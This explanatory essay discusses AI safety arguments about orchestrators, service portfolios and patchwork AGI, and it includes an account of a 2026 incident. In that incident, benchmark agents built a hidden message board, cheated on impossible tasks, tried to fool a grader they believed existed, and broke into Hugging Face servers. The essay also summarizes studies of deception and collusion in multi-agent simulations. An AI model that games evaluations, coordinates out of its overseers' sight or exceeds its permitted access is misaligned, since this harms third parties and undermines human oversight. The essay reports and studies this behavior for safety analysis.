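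An *episode* is one attempt at a task, and training tries to raise its score. Orchestrator-8B, the small model in ToolOrchestra, has episodes of at most 50 turns, and nothing that happens afterward affects its score. Suppose developers instead scored the ferry's overseer after the ferry had been running for two years. Training would then favor anything that led to a good result at that point, such as ordering steel early. It might also favor hoarding money in case of trouble, or persuading the town council not to replace the overseer halfway through.

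Ngo adds that a goal-oriented overseer can use the services to pursue its own goals. He assumes that some combination of services can do most complex tasks well, because otherwise developers would choose another approach. A better portfolio therefore also makes a badly behaved overseer more dangerous. If the portfolio covers nearly all paid work, it can negotiate, trade and write software, and the overseer could use those abilities to keep itself running as well as to build a ferry.

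Broad knowledge alone doesn't produce such goals. According to Scott Alexander's blog review of Drexler's report, *Book Review* (2019), Drexler accepts that some tasks need a fairly complete model of the world, reasoning across many subjects and learning on the fly, but doesn't think a system with these abilities has to be an agent. Ngo's argument therefore depends most on the long episodes, because they would reward the overseer for pursuing a distant outcome by whatever means worked. ToolOrchestra and Delegent don't test this because their tasks are far too short.

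The ferry also illustrates Ngo's dilemma that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system. A service that turns the town's order into finished plans needs little direction, but it has to make most of the project's decisions itself. Calculating the stress on one beam is harmless, but directing thousands of services that each do a task that small takes knowledge of the whole ship.

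The dilemma is less severe for services that are powerful but narrow. AlphaFold is far better than people at predicting protein shapes, and nobody finds it hard to control. The dilemma comes from the need for breadth, which either the services or the component that directs them must provide. ToolOrchestra and Delegent both depend on a frontier model for breadth.

### Splitting the planner into parts

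Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer itself out of limited services. If so, Ngo wrote, their real disagreement is about how well a divided overseer would compete with an undivided one.

Section 26 does propose something like this for design. One service proposes designs, another simulates them, and another scores them, and none has the job of improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world. Drexler adds that strong training for a limited task discourages distractions, because time spent on anything else makes a system less efficient. This argument works well for a hull-design program, which gains nothing from studying local politics, but knowing which council members oppose a ferry could be part of the job of directing a ferry project.

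A limited planning service can also produce a plan with unlimited effects. In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop a service from answering a request to cure cancer with a plan that caused human extinction and involved deceiving anyone who might prevent it. People could reject such a plan if they read it, but he imagined a developer in a hurry having the service write plans for machines to carry out directly.

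Shah replied that any dangerous intermediate goals would then be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. He thought this made them easier to find and fix, although he couldn't really say why. One possible reason is that people can read a plan more easily than the goals inside a neural network. This helps only if someone reads the plan and it describes what will happen.

Drexler also argues, in section 28 of his report, that it makes no sense to treat curing cancer as a single task. Biomedical research consists of many jobs, such as running experiments, comparing proposals, managing projects and treating patients, and the law already requires people to oversee some of them. But Drexler expects AI to be able to automate the management as well as the technical work, so his answer to Wei Dai depends partly on whether people keep reviewing the managing systems' decisions.

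### Many agents without a common goal

In section 6, Drexler argues that a collection of agents need not act as one agent. AI safety researchers often describe an agent by a *utility function*, which scores each possible outcome by how much the agent prefers it. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average value of such a function. Drexler points out that even if each service meets these conditions, the collection may not, because there is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences.

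For example, suppose the town has three candidate ferries and three services that rank them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety service | A | B | C |
| Cost service | B | C | A |
| Comfort service | C | A | B |

Two of the three services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Each service's own ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

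This disproves the claim that a collection of rational agents must behave like a single one. But the town still needs to choose a ferry. If an orchestrator breaks the deadlock, its own ranking decides the outcome, so the collection acts on the orchestrator's preferences. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger for services that nobody directs than for services under a single orchestrator.

Drexler says that people could combine services to produce the behavior of a unitary agent, and that such behavior could also emerge by accident. He also mentions that separate services have a practical advantage, since a customer who distrusts one can consult its competitor. The town can do this only if it can reach the competitor without the orchestrator.

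### Leaving strategic choices to people

In section 27, Drexler expects people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding missiles and trading on financial markets, but to keep strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can also set a strategy in advance that allows a fast response. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an almost immediate counterstrike.

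For the ferry, the system would discard any design that was worse than another in some respect and better in none. The council would choose among the rest, perhaps between a fast ferry and a cheaper, slower one.

An adviser can still influence people by how it presents the options. In section 25, Drexler suggests training advisers on how well each option would work if people accepted it. Suppose ferry A would be worth $10 million to the town but has a 30 percent chance of approval, while ferry B would be worth $6 million and has a 90 percent chance. Training on expected results scores A at $3 million and B at $5.4 million, so it favors B and also rewards any exaggeration that makes approval more likely. Training on the value if accepted favors A and doesn't reward persuasion. Drexler admits that competition between developers may still favor advisers whose advice is appealing but harmful.

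This protects the council's final choice better than it protects the thousands of smaller decisions before it. If the orchestrator rules out the slow ferry in the third week, the council never sees it. Someone could look through the rejected designs, but that would take much of the time the system was meant to save.

Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Shah's summary, thought Drexler was imagining that senior decision makers would have planning services powerful enough to produce dangerously broad plans, and would restrict other people's access to those services. This would work only if fairly responsible organizations developed the services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. McCluskey found that plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

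### The open agency model

Drexler's later open agency model describes in more detail how people could direct a large project without giving one system control of it. Generative models, such as language models, write many different plans, most of which go unused. Other models criticize the plans and help people choose one. Agents with limited tasks, budgets and deadlines carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Independent monitors check the results so that people can change the plan.

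If the ferry's steel supplier went bankrupt, a monitor would report it, several models would propose replacements, and critics would compare the proposals. People would state the goal of delivering the ferry in their instructions to the models, and no single agent would have to pursue it for years.

Drexler says that these are roles, and that a highly capable general model could fill any or all of them. *Role Architectures*, his related proposal for language models, would give each model a role with set inputs and a set range of actions. Developers would then only have to make the model behave acceptably in that role, which is much easier than making it behave well in every situation.

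The open agency model is a stronger answer to Ngo than splitting the planner, because it adds outside checks to the division of work. But it no longer relies on narrow systems. Many of its planners, critics and monitors could be role-specialized agents, and if they all ran on the same general model, they might miss the same mistakes. Isotopes AI's team of critics used models from different companies for this reason.

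### The pressure to remove people

Both section 27 and the open agency model depend on people to choose and check. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push those people out. "Want" in the title is a metaphor for the advantage systems have when they can act for themselves.

Part of the advantage is speed. Amdahl's law applies the arithmetic of the hotel example to time. Suppose designing a ferry takes 100 weeks, including 10 weeks for people to review the work. Skipping the reviews would save 10 percent of the time. If AI then cuts the other 90 weeks to one, the reviews take 10 of the remaining 11 weeks, and skipping them would make the project 11 times as fast.

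Human involvement may also stop improving the result. Branwen describes a form of chess in which each side is a person with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. In other settings, people who rely on a system may lose the skill to check it, or trust it so much that they stop checking.

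Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a ferry design system that can order a test of a model hull gets the measurement it needs most, instead of having to work with existing data. An agent can also refrain from acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a system that can only advise. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for reaching a goal would use all the resources of the person who asked for it, including the AI.

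Other writers also expect pressure to build agents. Alexander, in *Book Review*, thought people would eventually build them because systems that only suggest plans are less effective, and wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI developers are already trying to make their systems more like agents because it makes business sense and users want it.

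Drexler's report answers this kind of argument. He accepts that people will want agents for particular tasks, and counts such agents among the services, but he thinks people still don't need one agent with every ability. Human oversight is also part of design work, because the aim is to give people what they want, and delivering the wrong ferry ten weeks sooner would not do that.

How long this answer holds depends on what the people contribute. Suppose ten weeks of review cost the town $500,000 in delay, and the reviewers have a 5 percent chance of catching a mistake that would cost $20 million. The review is worth $1 million on average, so the town should keep it. If better AI reduces that chance to 1 percent, the review is worth only $200,000, and the town has a financial reason to drop it. But designers don't learn from better engineering whether the islanders would rather have a faster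 crossing or a lower fare. Drexler's argument therefore holds up longer for choices about what people want than for catching errors.

Ngo applies the argument to a company's chief executive. If the executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company no longer needs the executive. The company might then merge its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

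The two are therefore closer than their disagreement about design suggests. Branwen also accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the proposed changes as output grew faster than the number of reviewers. The study covers only one company, though, and people there remained in charge.

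### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would permit narrow AI tools but stop systems that combine all three. Whether a portfolio of specialized systems passes this test depends on whether a regulator applies it to each part or to the whole assembly.

The ratings in this table are rough judgments about possible versions of the ferry system.

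| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull design program | Low | Low | High |
| Small orchestrator with nothing to direct | High | High | Low |
| Orchestrator with strong services for ferries only | High | Low | High |
| Orchestrator with strong services for most kinds of work | High | High | High |
| The same, but people approve every important step | Low | High | High |

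The hull program and the small orchestrator each lack at least one of the three properties. But when the orchestrator can call on strong services for most kinds of work, the combined system has all three, because one part can supply what another lacks. A regulator who tested every component separately could approve them all without discovering what the combined system can do.

To stop the systems it targets, Aguirre's proposal has to cover assemblies, which makes it harder to enforce. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but customers may later connect it to other systems, as in Wei Dai's example of joining a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. An inspector would need to know which services an orchestrator can call, what it may do without permission, and how long it can keep working toward a goal. Because all three properties come in degrees, the inspector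 would also have to decide how much of each is too much.

The proposal also affects how many tasks a legal portfolio could cover. A portfolio that does nearly all paid work is general by definition, and it has to be good at that work to be worth using, so autonomy is the property left to limit. A comprehensive portfolio could be legal if people approved its important decisions, while budgets and deadlines limited what it did in between. Those people would be a bottleneck, and their employers would gain more by removing them as the rest of the portfolio improved.

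Separate fixed workflows for common jobs would avoid much of this problem. A town could use one to design a standard ferry, and no component would be able to take on a different project. But people would have to write each workflow and handle unusual projects themselves, so the systems would probably cover fewer tasks.

### When the orchestrator carries the risk

The orchestrator carries most of the risk when it can decide how to reach a long-term goal and call on services that do whatever it asks. Wide knowledge and a memory that lasts from one project to the next make this more dangerous. An orchestrator that plans one ferry within a fixed budget, then hands the plan to people who can reject it, carries much less risk, even if it runs on a general model.

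A carefully designed orchestrator would not prevent every risk. A criminal could still misuse a powerful service directly, and general ability could arise among many agents without a central director.

Experiments could test Ngo's argument about the overseer. Researchers could give several orchestrators the same services and simulated projects, but score some at the end of each task and others on results much later. If the orchestrators scored on later results more often hoarded money, avoided inspections or called services that the project didn't need, that would support his argument. If they didn't, even when doing so would have raised their scores, the argument would look weaker.

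It would also help to compare a single planner with Drexler's separate proposers, critics and monitors on long, unfamiliar projects. If the separate roles did about as well at a similar cost, developers would have little reason to give one system control. Google's experiment suggests that the result will vary by task, but its tasks were far shorter than designing a ferry.

In real companies, the most useful evidence would be how often people change what an orchestrator proposes. A town could test its reviewers by slipping a few flawed plans into the approval process. If the reviewers rarely changed the orchestrator's plans and also approved nearly all the flawed ones, the orchestrator would effectively be making the decisions, regardless of who signed them.

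## Google DeepMind's patchwork hypothesis and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A network of machines can do damage that nobody planned, even if every machine in it works correctly. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a stock market crash in which one sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs. The market temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes, although no program malfunctioned.

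Those programs could only trade, but researchers at Google DeepMind think a network of AI agents could come to do almost any kind of work in a similarly unplanned way. If they are right, a portfolio could become dangerous even if nobody adds an orchestrator.

### How a network could become general

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall well short of AGI but have complementary skills. Most safety methods assume a single system whose developer can test it and add safeguards. A patchwork that formed by itself would have no such developer, and people might not notice it at first.

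Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner. He proposed a collection of services as an alternative to a dangerous general agent, but they worry that such a collection could itself become one. They are less worried about modular systems that somebody builds on purpose, because the builder can include safeguards.

Google DeepMind illustrates the hypothesis with a financial report. Agent A receives the assignment and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to find trends in the figures, and agent A combines everything into a summary. The group can analyze a company's finances, although none of its members can do so alone.

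These agents differ partly in their tools, since B can search and D can run code. One general model with all the tools might write the report by itself. Kim and colleagues' single agents could answer some financial questions, though centralized teams did much better. The example also includes an orchestrator, agent A, so it doesn't show that a network can work without one.

Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to drive the growth of such networks. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They argue that even if frontier models became much cheaper, a customized model might still cost slightly less. Demand would produce many inexpensive agents for particular needs, along with routers and other software to direct work among them.

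A slightly lower price may not cover the fixed cost of a specialist, so the argument supports cheap agents in general more strongly than narrow ones. Gu and Lin's cheap assistants, for example, were small general models.

The speed of the process depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call transaction costs, which include much of a portfolio's integration cost. When firms adopted electricity and computers, measured productivity suffered at first while they reorganized, and the large gains came later. If agents are similarly hard to put to work, firms will connect few of them and general ability will take longer to emerge. If standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent (a protocol for communication between agents) remove nearly all transaction costs, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

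Supporters of portfolios of specialized systems face a conflict, because the easy connections they need between systems would also make an unplanned network more likely. But standards alone probably won't remove the difficulty of connecting systems, because people would still have to handle exceptions and take responsibility.

### With or without an orchestrator

A patchwork could form gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing tools. In the sudden case, the network already has the skills it needs and lacks only a way to coordinate them.

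ToolOrchestra is weak evidence against a large jump of this kind, because most of its ability came from the models it could call rather than from training in how to direct them. But this is only one experiment, with a small orchestrator.

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could also form without an orchestrator. Agents could find each other through directories, then ask for help or buy the skills they lack. The hotel's complaints agent might pay a translation agent to read a letter in Portuguese, and the translation agent might pay a third to identify a legal term. The chain would form through individually sensible purchases, without anyone having designed it.

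The network might also include people. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a boiler, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

There might be no clear moment when general ability arrives. The researchers suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

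### Do different systems have different gaps?

The hypothesis assumes that no single model or agent has come close to having all the abilities AGI needs, such as perception, memory, reasoning and creativity. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a model can reason at the level of a doctoral student and then make an embarrassing mistake on something easy. They also say most models can't yet handle software tasks longer than about three hours, though the best models have since gone well past that.

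The rest of the premise still held in late 2026, though less clearly. General models could write olympiad proofs, fix software and answer doctors' questions, so "not close" was too strong for much of the work people do in text and code. But even the best agents failed most of the freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's results and most of the long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's test.

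A network can fill these gaps only if its members fail at different tasks. Suppose five agents can each do 60 percent of all tasks, and a task is covered if at least one of them can do it. If their failures are independent, together they cover about 99 percent of tasks (1 − 0.4⁵). If they all fail at the same tasks, they still cover only 60 percent.

Agents that run on the same general model probably share many of its weaknesses. For example, AI agents generally have trouble with 3D design software, so a team of them would too. A system like AlphaFold adds an ability that chatbots lack, so true specialists could contribute more breadth to a patchwork than extra copies of a general model.

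If developers build a single AGI first, the patchwork hypothesis will have been wrong about the order of events. Tomašev and colleagues argue that their safeguards would still be useful, because several AGIs might interact.

### Four layers of safeguards

The researchers propose that agents trade with each other in controlled markets. Four layers of safeguards would protect these markets.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
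|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents deal with each other | Limited contact with outside systems, identities tied to legal owners, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop an agent and any work it has delegated |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch dangers that the rules didn't anticipate | Records of which agents work together, independent human overseers, test attacks |
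| Regulation | Add authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can gather |

An agent might, for instance, have to pay a deposit before doing high-stakes work, and lose the deposit if an independent checker found that it had been malicious or negligent.

Several layers help most when they have different weaknesses. If each of four layers misses a tenth of dangerous events and the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four miss the same events, one in ten gets through.

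Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge serious difficulties. Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but harm can also spread through each connection to it. People can approve important actions, but a fast network could send them more requests than they can read. Safer agents may also cost more and lose customers, unless buyers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

Even so, the researchers think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could observe transactions between agents instead of trying to interpret one system's hidden reasoning.

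### Laws that assess one model at a time

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for powerful general models, and its Article 51 deals with general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". To count as general-purpose, a model must show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can qualify as a systemic risk if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Providers of these models have additional duties to assess and reduce risks.

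A portfolio's total computation could far exceed the threshold without any of its systems reaching it. If developers train 1,000 specialist systems with 10²³ operations each, the total is 10²⁶, ten times the threshold, but each system uses only a hundredth of the threshold amount.

Adding up the totals wouldn't bring the portfolio under these rules either, because its systems aren't general-purpose models. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose. But if a team of role-specialized agents all run on one frontier model, that model is subject to the rules, however narrow the agents' roles are.

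The law has a more flexible provision that might cover an orchestrator. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A small general orchestrator could therefore qualify because of the services it can call, even if it took little computation to train.

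This doesn't help much if there is no orchestrator. The European Commission says the Act does not treat AI agents as a separate category, so they fall under its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. Each agent may therefore have a responsible provider, but a network that forms among several companies' agents has no provider of its own. To assess it, a regulator would need records from all the companies.

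### A message board nobody had planned

The closest real event to an unplanned collective happened in July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work on its own task in isolation. Some of them found a way to communicate, and together they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

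*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

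The incident began with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on the evening of July 8 one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

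Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. OpenAI used no such grader, yet much of the agents' later work, including most of the effort behind the attack, went into trying to understand or fool one. This shared mistake misdirected hundreds of agents, a more dramatic case of the error amplification that Kim and colleagues tried to measure.

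### How some agents became leaders

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it notes, and the new agent then started dividing the search for ways to cheat among other agents. While it was active, it wrote about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

Some agents passed parts of their assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to this coordinator. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly used up to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. One recruiter urged a reluctant agent to keep its commitment because the results could help hundreds of others.

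Many agents accepted this agent's assignments, although no person had made it a leader. Its large budget and the founder's notes put it in a good position to coordinate.

The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. It grew out of the founder's interest in a restricted dataset there, which another agent pursued the next day. Later, an agent that had gained deeper access to the company's systems became one of the main coordinators and assigned others to separate parts of the attack. The earlier coordinator also assigned some work, but seemed to disengage when it didn't produce the results it was seeking.

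Most agents didn't need an order to join. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, more than 90 percent took part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Ninety-seven wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help the other agents.

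The agents also developed rules for working together. They named "owners" for shared resources and used "hold" and "veto" to stop actions that might interfere with another agent's work. When one agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But the rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none of them answered.

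Ethical objections rarely stopped the agents. One refused to join because it recognized the attack as malicious, and a few limited what they did. Only three to six agents considered telling a person, and none did.

Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from losing the coordinators, because so many other agents stopped too.

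The account has some weaknesses because the three people behind it had far more material than they could read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have overstated how impressive the coordination was.

### Collective action without specialists

The incident shows that agents can act together without being assigned to, and that some can emerge as coordinators. Ngo worried about an overseer that developers would train to combine services, but these agents took on that role during the work. A company's agents may therefore have an orchestrator even if the company didn't install one.

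The cooperation did stem partly from the models' training, though. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. After the incident, it found that some models had occasionally learned during training to use improvised channels, even when the tool was unavailable, and that training had then reinforced this behavior. Models without such training might have been less likely to cooperate.

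The incident provides much less evidence about specialist systems. About 95 percent of the agents ran on one internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, both general models. The agents differed more in their tasks, budgets and discoveries than in their abilities. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone, even with a lot of time. But those milestones were all in hacking and cheating on the benchmark, so they don't show that a group of limited agents can become generally capable.

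A portfolio of true specialists would be much less likely to behave this way. AlphaFold can't read a note asking for help, and a fixed workflow wouldn't let it answer one. Role-specialized agents lack this protection because they run on a general model that can understand almost any message. The agents in the incident also had narrow instructions to use only the intended flaw in each program, but many ignored them when their tasks proved impossible.

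Conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had given some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The incident also tests the claim that a network is easier to govern because people can see its transactions. The agents left a huge written record, but the people who could have stopped them didn't recognize its importance. An internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board in May. On June 27, responders investigating an alert linked the alert to similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI detected the suspicious July activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended.

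An automatic halt, one of the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose, might have worked better. These agents were supposed to have no contact at all, so a monitor that could recognize messages between them could have stopped the run at the first one. Deciding which messages should trigger a halt would be much harder in a market where agents are supposed to talk.

Another limit of the EU's approach is that its rules for general-purpose models might not have applied to OpenAI's main model in this case, however much computation went into training it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and this one was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol,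 which is publicly available.

### Experiments on how groups behave

Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, so the incident can't show how much being in a group changed their behavior. Simulations allow closer observation. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents representing different parties did business with each other by email over a long period. The researchers compared the emails with the true state of the simulation and with the agents' recorded reasoning. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat.

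By the main measure, 12.6 percent of emails were misaligned. At least one appeared in each of the 20 runs, and in a given run about three quarters of the agents sent one. The simulation was not set up to provoke this behavior. It was associated with shortages and with how the other party behaved, but not with how well the model performed.

Those figures describe agents that compete for different clients, and they don't include a comparison with agents working alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with organizations of several agents on consultancy and software tasks, scoring the results on business goals and ethics. On average, the organizations did significantly better on business goals and worse on ethics, even when their agents had been trained to behave ethically.

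Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. A single agent that refused three of ten harmful requests and handled the other seven exactly as an organization would could get a higher average ethics score even though its completed work was no better. The researchers checked for this and found that single agents also produced substantially less harmful work from the same inputs. Human raters also judged the organizations' proposals to be less ethical.

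In a task about detecting sepsis in intensive care, single agents tended to put more weight on avoiding missed cases than the organizations did. Dividing the work might explain some of this. An agent asked only to reduce false alarms may have little reason to think about the patients whose infections the system misses, whereas an agent designing the whole system has to consider both false alarms and missed infections.
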